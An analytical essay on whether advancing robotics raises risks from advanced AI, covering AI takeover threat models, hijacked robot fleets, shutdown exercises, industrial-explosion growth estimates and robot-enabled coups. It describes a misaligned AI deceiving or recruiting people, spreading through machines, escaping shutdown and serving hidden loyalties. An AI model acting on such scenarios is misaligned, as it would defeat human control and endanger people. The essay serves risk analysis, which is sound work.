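An AI that took power through people could order robot factories afterward, just as a government orders roads. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argues that humanity would probably never regain control once it was lost, which would leave the AI billions of years to carry out its plans. A shortage of robots at the time of the takeover would then only delay the AI's independence from people.

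So holding back robotics would mainly protect people from an AI that could destroy them but couldn't recruit, deceive or rule them. That may be a narrow range of ability, but it could still matter, because the first misaligned systems to attempt a takeover may be fairly limited, and an attempt that relies on thousands of people is easier to expose than one that relies on machines. Coefficient Giving lists strengthening AI's reliance on people as an open research question. The argument against robotics is strong when the risk is extinction, but much weaker when it is a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

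### Millions of robots and one software update

Robots could also be dangerous well before AI is self-sufficient, if a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AGI takes control of them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine this risk for RAND in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots, along with humanoids, so millions are already in use. They warn that if these machines become capable enough, an attacker might need only one software update to control large numbers of them.

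Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for a trusted employee who turns against an organisation. A household robot doesn't need to break in, and the family is used to seeing it pick things up. They consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones, because a hacked humanoid could do much of what a hostile person could, while a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is a nuisance. They are most worried about robots that can move around freely, handle objects well and carry enough computing power to run AGI on board.

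Vermeer and colleagues still think the benefits of capable robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. It is far from certain that companies will, but this favourable judgement makes the paper hard to use as a general case against robotics. The paper also analyses possible threats rather than forecasting them, and it gives no probability for the worst scenarios. Vermeer and colleagues do recommend ways to design safer robots, which would give a roboticist something useful to work on.

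A single fault can affect a whole fleet of robotaxis, even with no attacker. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued the recall in June after several of its cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas a bad human driver endangers the people near one car. But a company that finds a fault can also correct it in every car.

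A robot system far less capable than an army might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving suggests that one able to attack world leaders, or to run a biology laboratory unattended, may be dangerous enough. A misaligned AI that still needed people to keep its power on could use such a system, but only if it gave little weight to its own survival or expected enough people to survive and keep working.

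### Switching off a fleet

When a chatbot misbehaves, the company that runs it can usually shut it down. But a robot may carry its software on board and keep working without a network connection. Its owner, its manufacturer and the company that wrote its software may be in different countries, and perhaps none of them can stop it alone.

Another RAND team tested how officials might respond to an emergency of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise the team ran four times with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played senior advisers to the American president. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were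 spreading through such systems worldwide.

In all four runs, the participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Such a shutdown would require many companies, including foreign ones, to cooperate quickly. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines, since an attacker who controlled the software might also control a software switch. Participants in two of the runs worried about security and civil rights, because anyone who could use such switches would have a great deal of power.

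The exercise is limited because Smith and colleagues invented the crisis and nobody tried to shut down a real fleet. But the participants included people who had held the jobs they were playing, so their doubts about whether a plan existed deserve some weight.

Stopping a robot is not always safe either. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside because the doors wouldn't open or they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. A drone needs somewhere to land, and a robot lifting a patient can't just let go. Designers have to decide in advance what each machine should do in each situation when it is switched off.

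A shutdown also becomes more harmful as people come to rely on robots. If robots deliver a city's food and maintain its water supply, switching them off could cause a second emergency. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to know about such side effects before acting. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots had taken over much of the work of running essential services, too few trained people might be left to restore them. People would then depend more on AI, which would itself need people less, and officials might hesitate to shut it down even with a working switch.

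Robots have some weaknesses that software lacks. They can't copy themselves across a network in seconds, people can see them, and they need regular charging. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of power in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. The incident shows that a fleet stops when it can't recharge, so human control of charging points and spare parts could be a useful safeguard, as long as companies didn't hand that work to robots too.

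Physical harm may be permanent, and this is the hardest difference to design around. Engineers can often restore deleted files or return a model to an earlier version, but they can't bring back someone a robot has killed. RAND has noted several recent cases of AI agents causing unintended damage, and similar errors by agents controlling machines could injure people before anyone stepped in. Learning from failures is a sensible way to teach a robot to fold shirts, but it doesn't work if a failure leaves nobody able to retrain the robots.

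## Whether it is safer for capable robots to come sooner or later

AI will depend on people until there are enough robots to replace them, so the danger depends partly on how fast robots can multiply. Once robots can do every job involved in making robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits how many there are. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow. They describe it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note and which was published by Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

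They expect the explosion to start after AI has automated much cognitive work, and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots. They also think a faster explosion would let a misaligned AI overthrow humanity sooner, all else being equal. Robots could also speed up AI development by building more power stations and chip factories.

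### From earpieces to robot factories

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. The set-up resembles Cotra's example of workers with cameras and earpieces, and the AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three rough figures:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
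- Firms become about three times as productive, which is the gap between a top firm and an average one.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI now does.

The product is 12, which they round to ten. Even ten looks high, because firms differ partly in their equipment, which good advice doesn't change, and because a factory that makes ten times as much needs far more steel and electricity. But this stage needs no robots, so holding back robotics wouldn't prevent it.

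In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Growth then speeds up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and each takes a year, the next three take 18 months in total.

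The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything and their numbers double in days or weeks. The main evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The research group Epoch AI accepts in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that living things show such speeds are physically possible, but considers this weak evidence about what AI could build.

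### Two estimates of the doubling time

The start of the second stage matters most for someone choosing a career now. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots for the first time if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies and the machines were no better than today's.

The first estimate is of how long factories take to produce their own value in new goods. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital such as buildings and machines.

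doubling time = value of capital / value added per year = 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this calculation. It leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, but they expect robots to offset this by working day and night. They also think superhuman AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

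That last factor is the weakest assumption. It comes from differences between ordinary and excellent workers and firms today, and nobody knows whether better management could get that much more out of the same machine tools. Without it, the estimate stays at around two years.

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI control makes it twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. They estimate that the robot would cost about $100,000.

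doubling time = cost of robot / value of its work per year = 100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 5 months

They consider this too fast, because the price of a robot today covers only the use of an existing factory. If the number of robots doubled every few months, they would soon need new factories and would have to build them in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Cheap AI labour might halve the cost of construction, which would bring the estimate back down to about a year or less.

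The weakest assumption here is that a robot's work is worth a human wage. Wages are high partly because workers are scarce compared with machines. If there were hundreds of millions of robots, an extra worker would be worth much less, and machine tools and electricity would be scarce instead. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the other.

The main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix concludes that it will probably take "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

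### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, who expects AGI to be able to operate robots almost as soon as it arrives, made a similar estimate with much more detailed data. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses official 2017 figures on what 402 American industries buy from one another and what equipment each owns.

A made-up economy with one product shows how the calculation works. Suppose that making $1 of output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires equipment worth 60 cents. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 40 cents buys more equipment, so the economy grows at 0.40/0.60, or 67% a year. The new equipment also produces output, so growth compounds and output doubles in 0.69/0.67 years, or about a year.

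With hundreds of industries, each of these numbers becomes a table:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials each industry uses, D gives the equipment it wears out, and K gives the equipment it needs. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The solution gives the fastest rate g at which all the industries can grow together and the mix of industries that allows it, which is heavy on machinery, metals and construction.

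Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, using the production methods of 2017 with robots and computers in place of workers. With construction delays, doubling would take longer, but still well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months, and in an economy that gave up fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. The cost of robots hardly matters, because they are a small part of the equipment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he assumes the robots' bodies and computing are ten times as expensive, and output still doubles in just over two years.

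This is better evidence than either of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates because it includes the mines and power stations that factories need. It is conservative in one respect, since it assumes no new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets production methods adapt, and his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

But Binder leaves out some of the hardest parts. In a reply to a comment on the first instalment, he says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already done, so a roboticist can't use his growth rate to judge how much that research matters. Another commenter thought advanced chips might be a bottleneck, because companies can't quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder doubts it, since chips are a small share of the equipment, but he admits he hasn't investigated in detail and that a larger industry in his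 data could be hiding the problem.

He also says little about whether people would let any of this happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum objected, rightly, it seems, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Today's economy is also far from the mix of production that would grow fastest, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and too few machines that make machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift to that mix while keeping people's consumption at its present level. In his model, energy production takes about four years to double for the first time and roughly half as long to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if factories run around the clock.

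### How many robots factories could make by 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but they don't expect that to be a reliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

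They then imagine that robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. Past surges in demand give some idea of how manufacturers would respond. In the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, this yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

Factories take time to build, however much money is available. Tesla's Shanghai plant started trial production eight months after construction began, and a Chinese company would need about six to nine months at best. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though converting a car factory can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

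The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has between 20 and 40 of them. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers, one important type, each year. Denain and Rivière's standard humanoid needs six of these, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

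Denain and Rivière think that if the jump in demand came at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if the supply of reducers grows quickly, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

These figures fit Binder's fairly well, though they seem low next to talk of an explosion. Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year when the jump in demand arrives. Going from there to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years would require production to double every nine to twelve months. They also assume that human engineers and workers do everything, without help from robots. The ordinary economy can therefore expand a small industry about as fast as Binder thinks robots could expand a whole economy, but it can't keep that up once robots need a large share of the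 world's metal and electricity.

### The case for sooner

If robots arrived while AI was still fairly limited, people would have years to get used to them. Engineers would learn from accidents, and governments could write rules before robots were widespread. Nobody appears to have published a case for speeding up robotics on these grounds. The closest argument, which Grace listed among the objections to slowing down AI in general, is that faster work now makes later progress smoother, and that this matters more than having extra time.

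This view may lack a defender only because few people have thought about it. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss why the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Having robots early wouldn't necessarily make the change after AGI more gradual. Suppose robot numbers double every year once AGI arrives. A world that starts with 200,000 robots would add 200,000 in the first year, while one that starts with 3 million would add 3 million. The second world would have had more practice with robots, but it would also have to absorb far more of them at the most dangerous time.

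Accidents probably teach something. Waymo, for example, found its construction-site fault when it had only a few thousand cars to fix. But a robotaxi that drives onto a closed ramp shows very little about what a misaligned AGI would do with a fleet. A small number of robots used for many years would also provide much of this experience. The model of small-scale learning in *Technology Speed Limits* supports using a few robots in this way, and gives no reason to build millions early.

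The argument about rules has better support. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start making rules now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. They compare the institutions they have in mind to the agencies that made flying safe. They explicitly don't want to wait for a catastrophe or a near miss, and they don't suggest that earlier robots would help.

Still, it is hard to write good rules for machines that don't exist. Alt and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treats most uses of advanced physical AI as high-risk, but that engineers have no good technical way to meet its requirements for monitoring and oversight. Existing safety standards are mostly about avoiding forceful collisions, so they offer little help with robots that must touch things to do their work. Researchers will need capable robots to solve these problems, which is a fair reason to want some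 of them early, in laboratories and trials.

Wide use of robots could make rules harder to change. Alt and colleagues compare the problem to city planners trying to undo decades of building around cars. They also mention technologies that injured many workers before regulators restricted them.

### The case for later

Delaying capable robots would keep AI dependent on people for longer, giving alignment researchers more time before a misaligned AI could survive on its own. Cotra and Coefficient Giving both point out this dependence, but neither calls for slower robotics. Vermeer and colleagues come closer because they think restricting the spread of some robots, especially highly capable mobile ones, would be the most effective protection. But they want to limit certain combinations of abilities, and they worry about the economic cost. Only the LessWrong commenter who told the student to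 choose another career asked outright for less robotics research.

Binder doubts that anyone could hold robots back for long once AGI existed. If an American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if a country banned them, its rivals would grow richer. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. He is probably right about a permanent ban, but a delay of a few years before AGI would be much easier because today's robots aren't yet worth that much.

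One objection to waiting is that it could create an overhang. If robotics stalled while the rest of AI kept improving, motors, batteries and cameras would continue to get cheaper, and car factories could switch to making robots if there were demand. An advanced AI could then learn to control almost any machine within weeks, and investors would rush to build robots that hardly anyone had experience with, before anyone had written rules for them. AI could also direct human workers to build the factories, so even a world with very few robots might not have long to prepare.

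*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) gives the clearest account of how this could happen. Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, expects general AI models to control robots from the cloud. Today, engineers have to adapt a model to each type of robot, which is slow and takes a lot of effort. If a general model could work without that adaptation, any robot with an internet connection might become far more capable after a single software update. Isola sees both promise and risk in this, and mentions hacking, but he doesn't conclude that robots should come sooner, so the overhang argument for haste has no published defender either.

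The argument for building robots early also has a serious flaw, which is that doing so could enlarge the overhang. The sudden jump Isola describes requires robots that people have already built and connected. The more robots there are with good bodies and poor control, the more an advanced AI gains when it learns to use them. Better control software would shrink the overhang, because the robots would already be doing most of what they could do, but it would also lead companies to build more of them.

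Some of the precautions that Vermeer and colleagues suggest would help in either case. One is to let robots receive new software only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. Another is to give each robot only the hardware its job requires, so that a hijacker would gain less.

### Could AI solve robotics suddenly?

How much the overhang matters depends on whether a general AI could take over robots so quickly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in July, tested several language models on a range of simulated robots and one real robot dog. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. None got a fallen humanoid to stand up, and the best completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm. They did much better when they could give instructions to a robot model that could already move the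 robot, though on most tasks that robot model did better alone.

The language models were also too slow. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated each one.

This suggests that general models still depend heavily on ordinary robotics research. But the newer models were clearly better than the older ones, and GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo came only two months later, so a jump in ability within a year or two now seems plausible.

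Inference Magazine argued that better hardware needs slow physical testing. A reader objected that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot in hours, so a superintelligent AI should be able to do the same and could use the robots that already exist. Another commenter expected existing robots to be too few and too crude, so people would have to spend years building factories and doing research before the machines could continue without human help.

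Teleoperation offers a rough test of which of them is right. If today's robot bodies were good enough for most jobs, companies could already hire people in poor countries to operate the robots remotely, but few do. Slow connections and expensive robots may explain part of this, but the rarity of teleoperation still suggests that robots are limited by their bodies as well as their software. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, predicts plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. If he is right, many of the robots that companies build now will be poorly suited for an AGI to use, and the overhang will be smaller than the number of robots suggests.

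### What a head start is worth

Suppose that AGI arrives when there are S capable robots, that their number doubles every D years, and that AI needs N of them to do without people. The time until it has enough is

T = D × log₂(N / S)

Nobody knows N, so this example uses 100 million. If the number of robots doubles every year, reaching N takes about nine years from 200,000 robots and about five from 3 million. AI would therefore reach N a little under four years sooner with the larger stock. The difference would be the same if N were 20 million or a billion, because it depends only on the ratio between the two starting stocks. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

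| Doubling time | From 200,000 robots | From 3 million robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 2 years | 17.9 years | 10.1 years | 7.8 years |

Four more years in which AI needed people would be very valuable if alignment researchers used them well, but to get those years, the world would have to reach AGI with one-fifteenth as many robots. Four years is also probably an overestimate, because the example assumes that only robots make robots. In Binder's model the whole economy helps, and the number of robots grows from almost nothing to 20 million in about four years. If it started at 200,000, it would have to double about every seven months. A country with many car factories and machine tools could make up for a small stock of robots fairly quickly.

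Once robots are useful, manufacturing capacity limits how quickly their numbers grow, and research mainly determines when that growth begins. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, a breakthrough in ability causes demand to jump, and companies then spend much of the first year building capacity. A second breakthrough during that year would hardly change how many robots the factories produced. Since AGI could do its own research but would still need factories, today's research affects when AGI could become self-sufficient mostly by persuading companies to invest in production earlier.

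One person's effect on timing is small. If an average researcher brings all robot production forward by the 53 minutes estimated earlier, and the number of robots doubles every year, there will be 0.007% more robots at any later date, or about 210 more in a stock of 3 million. The exceptional researcher who speeds up robotics by 3.5 days adds about 20,000. Since it isn't clear whether earlier robots would be good or bad for safety, few people should choose or reject a robotics career because of its effect on timing.

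The exceptions are people who could change how fast factories make robots, and they may not be the people who worry most about AGI. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded three projects that could reduce the number of gearboxes a robot needs, according to Inference Magazine. If humanoids needed half as many planetary and cycloidal reducers, today's supply would be enough for a million robots a year instead of 500,000. That increase is equal to about a year of growth at the pace in the example. Work on gears and motors could therefore do more than a better learning algorithm to increase the number of robots available to an AGI when it arrived, so it may not be a safe choice for the student on the EA Forum, even though it does almost nothing for AI without a body.

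## Robots, military power and workers

Robots could also do great harm while doing what their owners want. Binder argues that governments have always needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Robots that can fight and work would reduce the need for both. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, since a would-be dictator would want perfectly obedient machines.

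### How robots could make a coup easier

In a coup, a small group illegally seizes control of the state, usually with help from part of the army. The plotters have to win over officers, any of whom might report them, and ordinary soldiers then have to carry out the orders. In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within hours.

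Alt and colleagues think an automated army would weaken this check, because the number of people who had to agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few at the top. It might happen in stages:

1. An army replaces soldiers with machines for ordinary reasons, such as saving its own soldiers' lives.
2. Fewer people help to carry out each order, so fewer can refuse.
3. A plotter gains control of the machines, either by already commanding them or by getting someone to program them with a hidden loyalty.
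4. The machines occupy government buildings and arrest opponents.
5. The new rulers use robots and automated surveillance to put down protests, and robot workers to keep the economy going through a strike.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, is the fullest study of the subject. It warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI. Most of this applies to AI in general, since AI could replace officials, plan a coup or break into computers without robots. But a plotter who wanted to do without soldiers would need machines that could use force.

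The more people a plotter needs, the more likely it is that one of them will stop the coup. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person has a 1% chance of refusing or informing on the others, and that one person doing either is enough to stop it. If the chances are independent, the probability that all n people go along is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten people and 0.004% for 1,000.

Real armies give much less protection than this. Human soldiers carried out the coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded, according to a count by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Soldiers' choices are not independent, because they often join whichever side they expect to win. But an order to fire on a crowd of their fellow citizens is one of the orders soldiers are most likely to refuse, so robots would make the most difference there.

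### Could the machines refuse?

Engineers could in principle build military robots that make coups harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI should refuse to help with a coup, that no single official should control it, and that outsiders should check it for hidden loyalties. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid to disobey.

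This is probably the best answer to the argument, but it depends on governments adopting the safeguards before they automate much of their armies. The usual promise is weaker, because it only requires a person to approve the use of force. That helps prevent a machine from shooting the wrong target but does little against a coup, since the person giving approval could be the plotter. To replace the check that soldiers provide, several people who don't answer to the same commander would have to agree. Armies have reasons to resist such a system, because it is slower and an enemy might find a way to trigger the refusals.

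### When rulers don't need taxpayers

Binder compares an automated state to an oil state. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every government in that position, since the state could tax or own the machines. Binder also notes that the economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to replace workers, as engines had replaced the horses that ploughed fields and carried cavalry.

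Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth is associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions might also stay democratic despite automation, although Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army.

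The comparison may understate the problem, because rulers of oil states still need people to guard the wells and run the ports, and those people can strike. On the other hand, the state might not own the robots. Alt and colleagues expect a few very large companies to own most of them, because a fleet requires factories, suppliers and repair centres. A government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have much more reason to listen to them than to anyone else.

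Binder doesn't think any of this is inevitable, because the machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals. His argument is about full automation, and while people still do work that robots can't, they keep some bargaining power, though those people may be a small group of technicians.

### How far armies have got with humanoids

China has gone furthest in planning for humanoids in war. *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. They show military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the technology to train them. Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit has an armed humanoid. The robots use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

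The US Army is at an earlier stage. Its xTechHumanoid contest drew 103 proposals, and nine companies showed their technology at a Marine Corps base in Virginia in September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026). Only one of the five winners built a whole humanoid, according to InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026). That robot has ballistic protection and impact-resistant joints. Two other winners make power systems, another makes touch sensors for fingertips, and the fifth makes software that turns a commander's intentions into robot actions. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) concludes that mass-produced robot soldiers are still a long way off.

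The American start-up Foundation Future Industries is more openly interested in combat. Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026) reports that it has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. The company says humanoids may become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Eric Trump, a son of the American president, has invested in the company and advises it, according to ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026).

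So far the company has sent two robots to Ukraine, for tests in reconnaissance and non-combat logistics. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. The new model can carry 91 kilograms. In late October the company was short of cash and paid its staff late. That gives it a reason to make ambitious promises to investors and generals, so its 2027 date deserves little weight.

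### Are humanoids the wrong robots to worry about?

Drones already kill people in large numbers without needing a humanoid body. On the ground, Ukraine's experience favours wheeled machines, which are cheaper than humanoids, last longer and survive better, according to *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026). In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) also expects simpler machines to win out over humanoids for now. Teaching a humanoid to load a dishwasher therefore seems to add little to military power.

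That is a good argument about today's wars, but a weaker one about coups. A drone can destroy a parliament building, but it can't search the offices, detain the members or guard the doors. These jobs involve stairs, door handles and people who resist, which is why armies still send soldiers to do them. In a 2025 paper that Baptista describes, Chinese military researchers studied a similar job, in which six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, join ground troops to clear a building room by room. They based the study on equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years, and did not say how the robots would treat civilians.

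General-purpose robots could therefore matter more for controlling a city than for winning a battle in open country. They would still have to be reliable and numerous, and a regime with plenty of loyal police might not bother with them.

### From a university laboratory to an army

One of the world's most popular robot dogs grew out of American military research. In *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, Martina (2026) traces the designs of the Chinese company Unitree to research on four-legged walking that the US Army and other military programmes funded at several universities. Ben Katz, who helped to develop the Mini Cheetah robot at MIT, told Reuters that Unitree's Go series had almost identical dimensions, "to the millimeter". The researchers had published their findings openly to help the field, so Unitree did nothing underhand in using them.

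Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, and the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Chinese state television has shown another Unitree model carrying a weapon on an exercise with Chinese troops. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, but in June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies. So research funded by one army helped supply a rival, through academic papers and a cheap consumer product.

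Research on walking transfers easily to military use because a robot needs much the same skill to cross a building site as a battlefield. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, says in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that engineers can do about 99% of the training for walking in simulation. Another team with a simulator and a similar robot could therefore repeat much of the work. Research on manipulation should transfer less easily because it depends more on recordings of particular tasks, and recordings of a task like folding shirts would be of little use to an army. But a general method for learning from a few demonstrations would help with military tasks too. Foundation says its software can learn some tasks from 60 demonstrations.

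Carry-over can also be indirect. Julian points out that robots that make cars more cheaply can also make weapons more cheaply. A better factory robot might help an army more this way than by being used on a battlefield.

Military interest in robotics isn't limited to weapons. A University of Maryland team won $1.5 million in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by using drones and Spot robot dogs to help sort casualties by urgency (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). A researcher could reasonably be proud of that work, but a robot that can find wounded people in rubble could also be used to find people who are hiding.

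### What companies have promised

In October 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, published an open letter promising not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. But the companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, and the letter set no penalty for breaking the promises.

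Such a promise can do little once a company has sold a machine, as the armed Unitree robot shows. Anyone with a workshop can bolt a gun to a robot that carries loads. Other companies never made the promise. Ghost Robotics, founded by researchers from the same Army-funded programme, supplies robots to American special forces. Foundation doesn't rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them, though it wants a person to make the final decision about force. A student who wants to avoid weapons work can use a company's promise to choose an employer, but the promise can't be relied on to control how the robots are used.

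### If China builds them anyway

Some people conclude that democracies have to lead in robotics, because otherwise China will. Binder's figures give this argument some support. An automated economy could outproduce any rival in shells and drones without needing workers to make them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's output.

China already dominates the industry. Its manufacturers shipped about 95% of humanoids in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures that Baptista cites. Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids that year, while no American company had mass-produced humanoids or robot dogs.

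But these figures are a poor reason for an individual to do robotics research. The United States led in research on robot dogs, but China got most of the industry because Chinese companies had subsidies, nearby component factories and investors who tolerated heavy losses. An American who publishes a better walking algorithm may help Chinese manufacturers at least as much as American ones. The argument is stronger for people who build factories or keep their results private, and very weak for academics.

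Alt and colleagues argue that international competition rewards governments and companies for deploying unsafe machines long before anyone has found good protections. If each side cuts corners because it expects the other to, both end up with worse robots and neither is safer. The competition argument also assumes that a democracy with a robot army would remain a democracy, which the coup argument puts in doubt. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but these problems mean that safeguards on who controls the machines matter at least as much as how many a country has.

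### What industrial robots did to jobs

Workers have bargaining power partly because employers need them, so evidence about jobs also bears on the political argument. The best-known study is by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They combined figures on robots in 19 industries with American census and labour data, and estimated how exposed each local labour market was to robots between 1990 and 2007. In simplified form,

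exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If a tenth of a town's jobs were in car making, for example, and carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers, the industry would raise the town's exposure by two robots per thousand workers. The economists then checked whether more exposed places did worse. American companies might buy robots because of something else happening to their industry, which could distort a simple comparison, so the economists used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology.

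*Robots and Jobs* reports that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of people have jobs, that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version, reports a larger loss of 5.6 workers per robot in the local area. The national figure is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. The areas most exposed to robots were not doing worse before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the losses.

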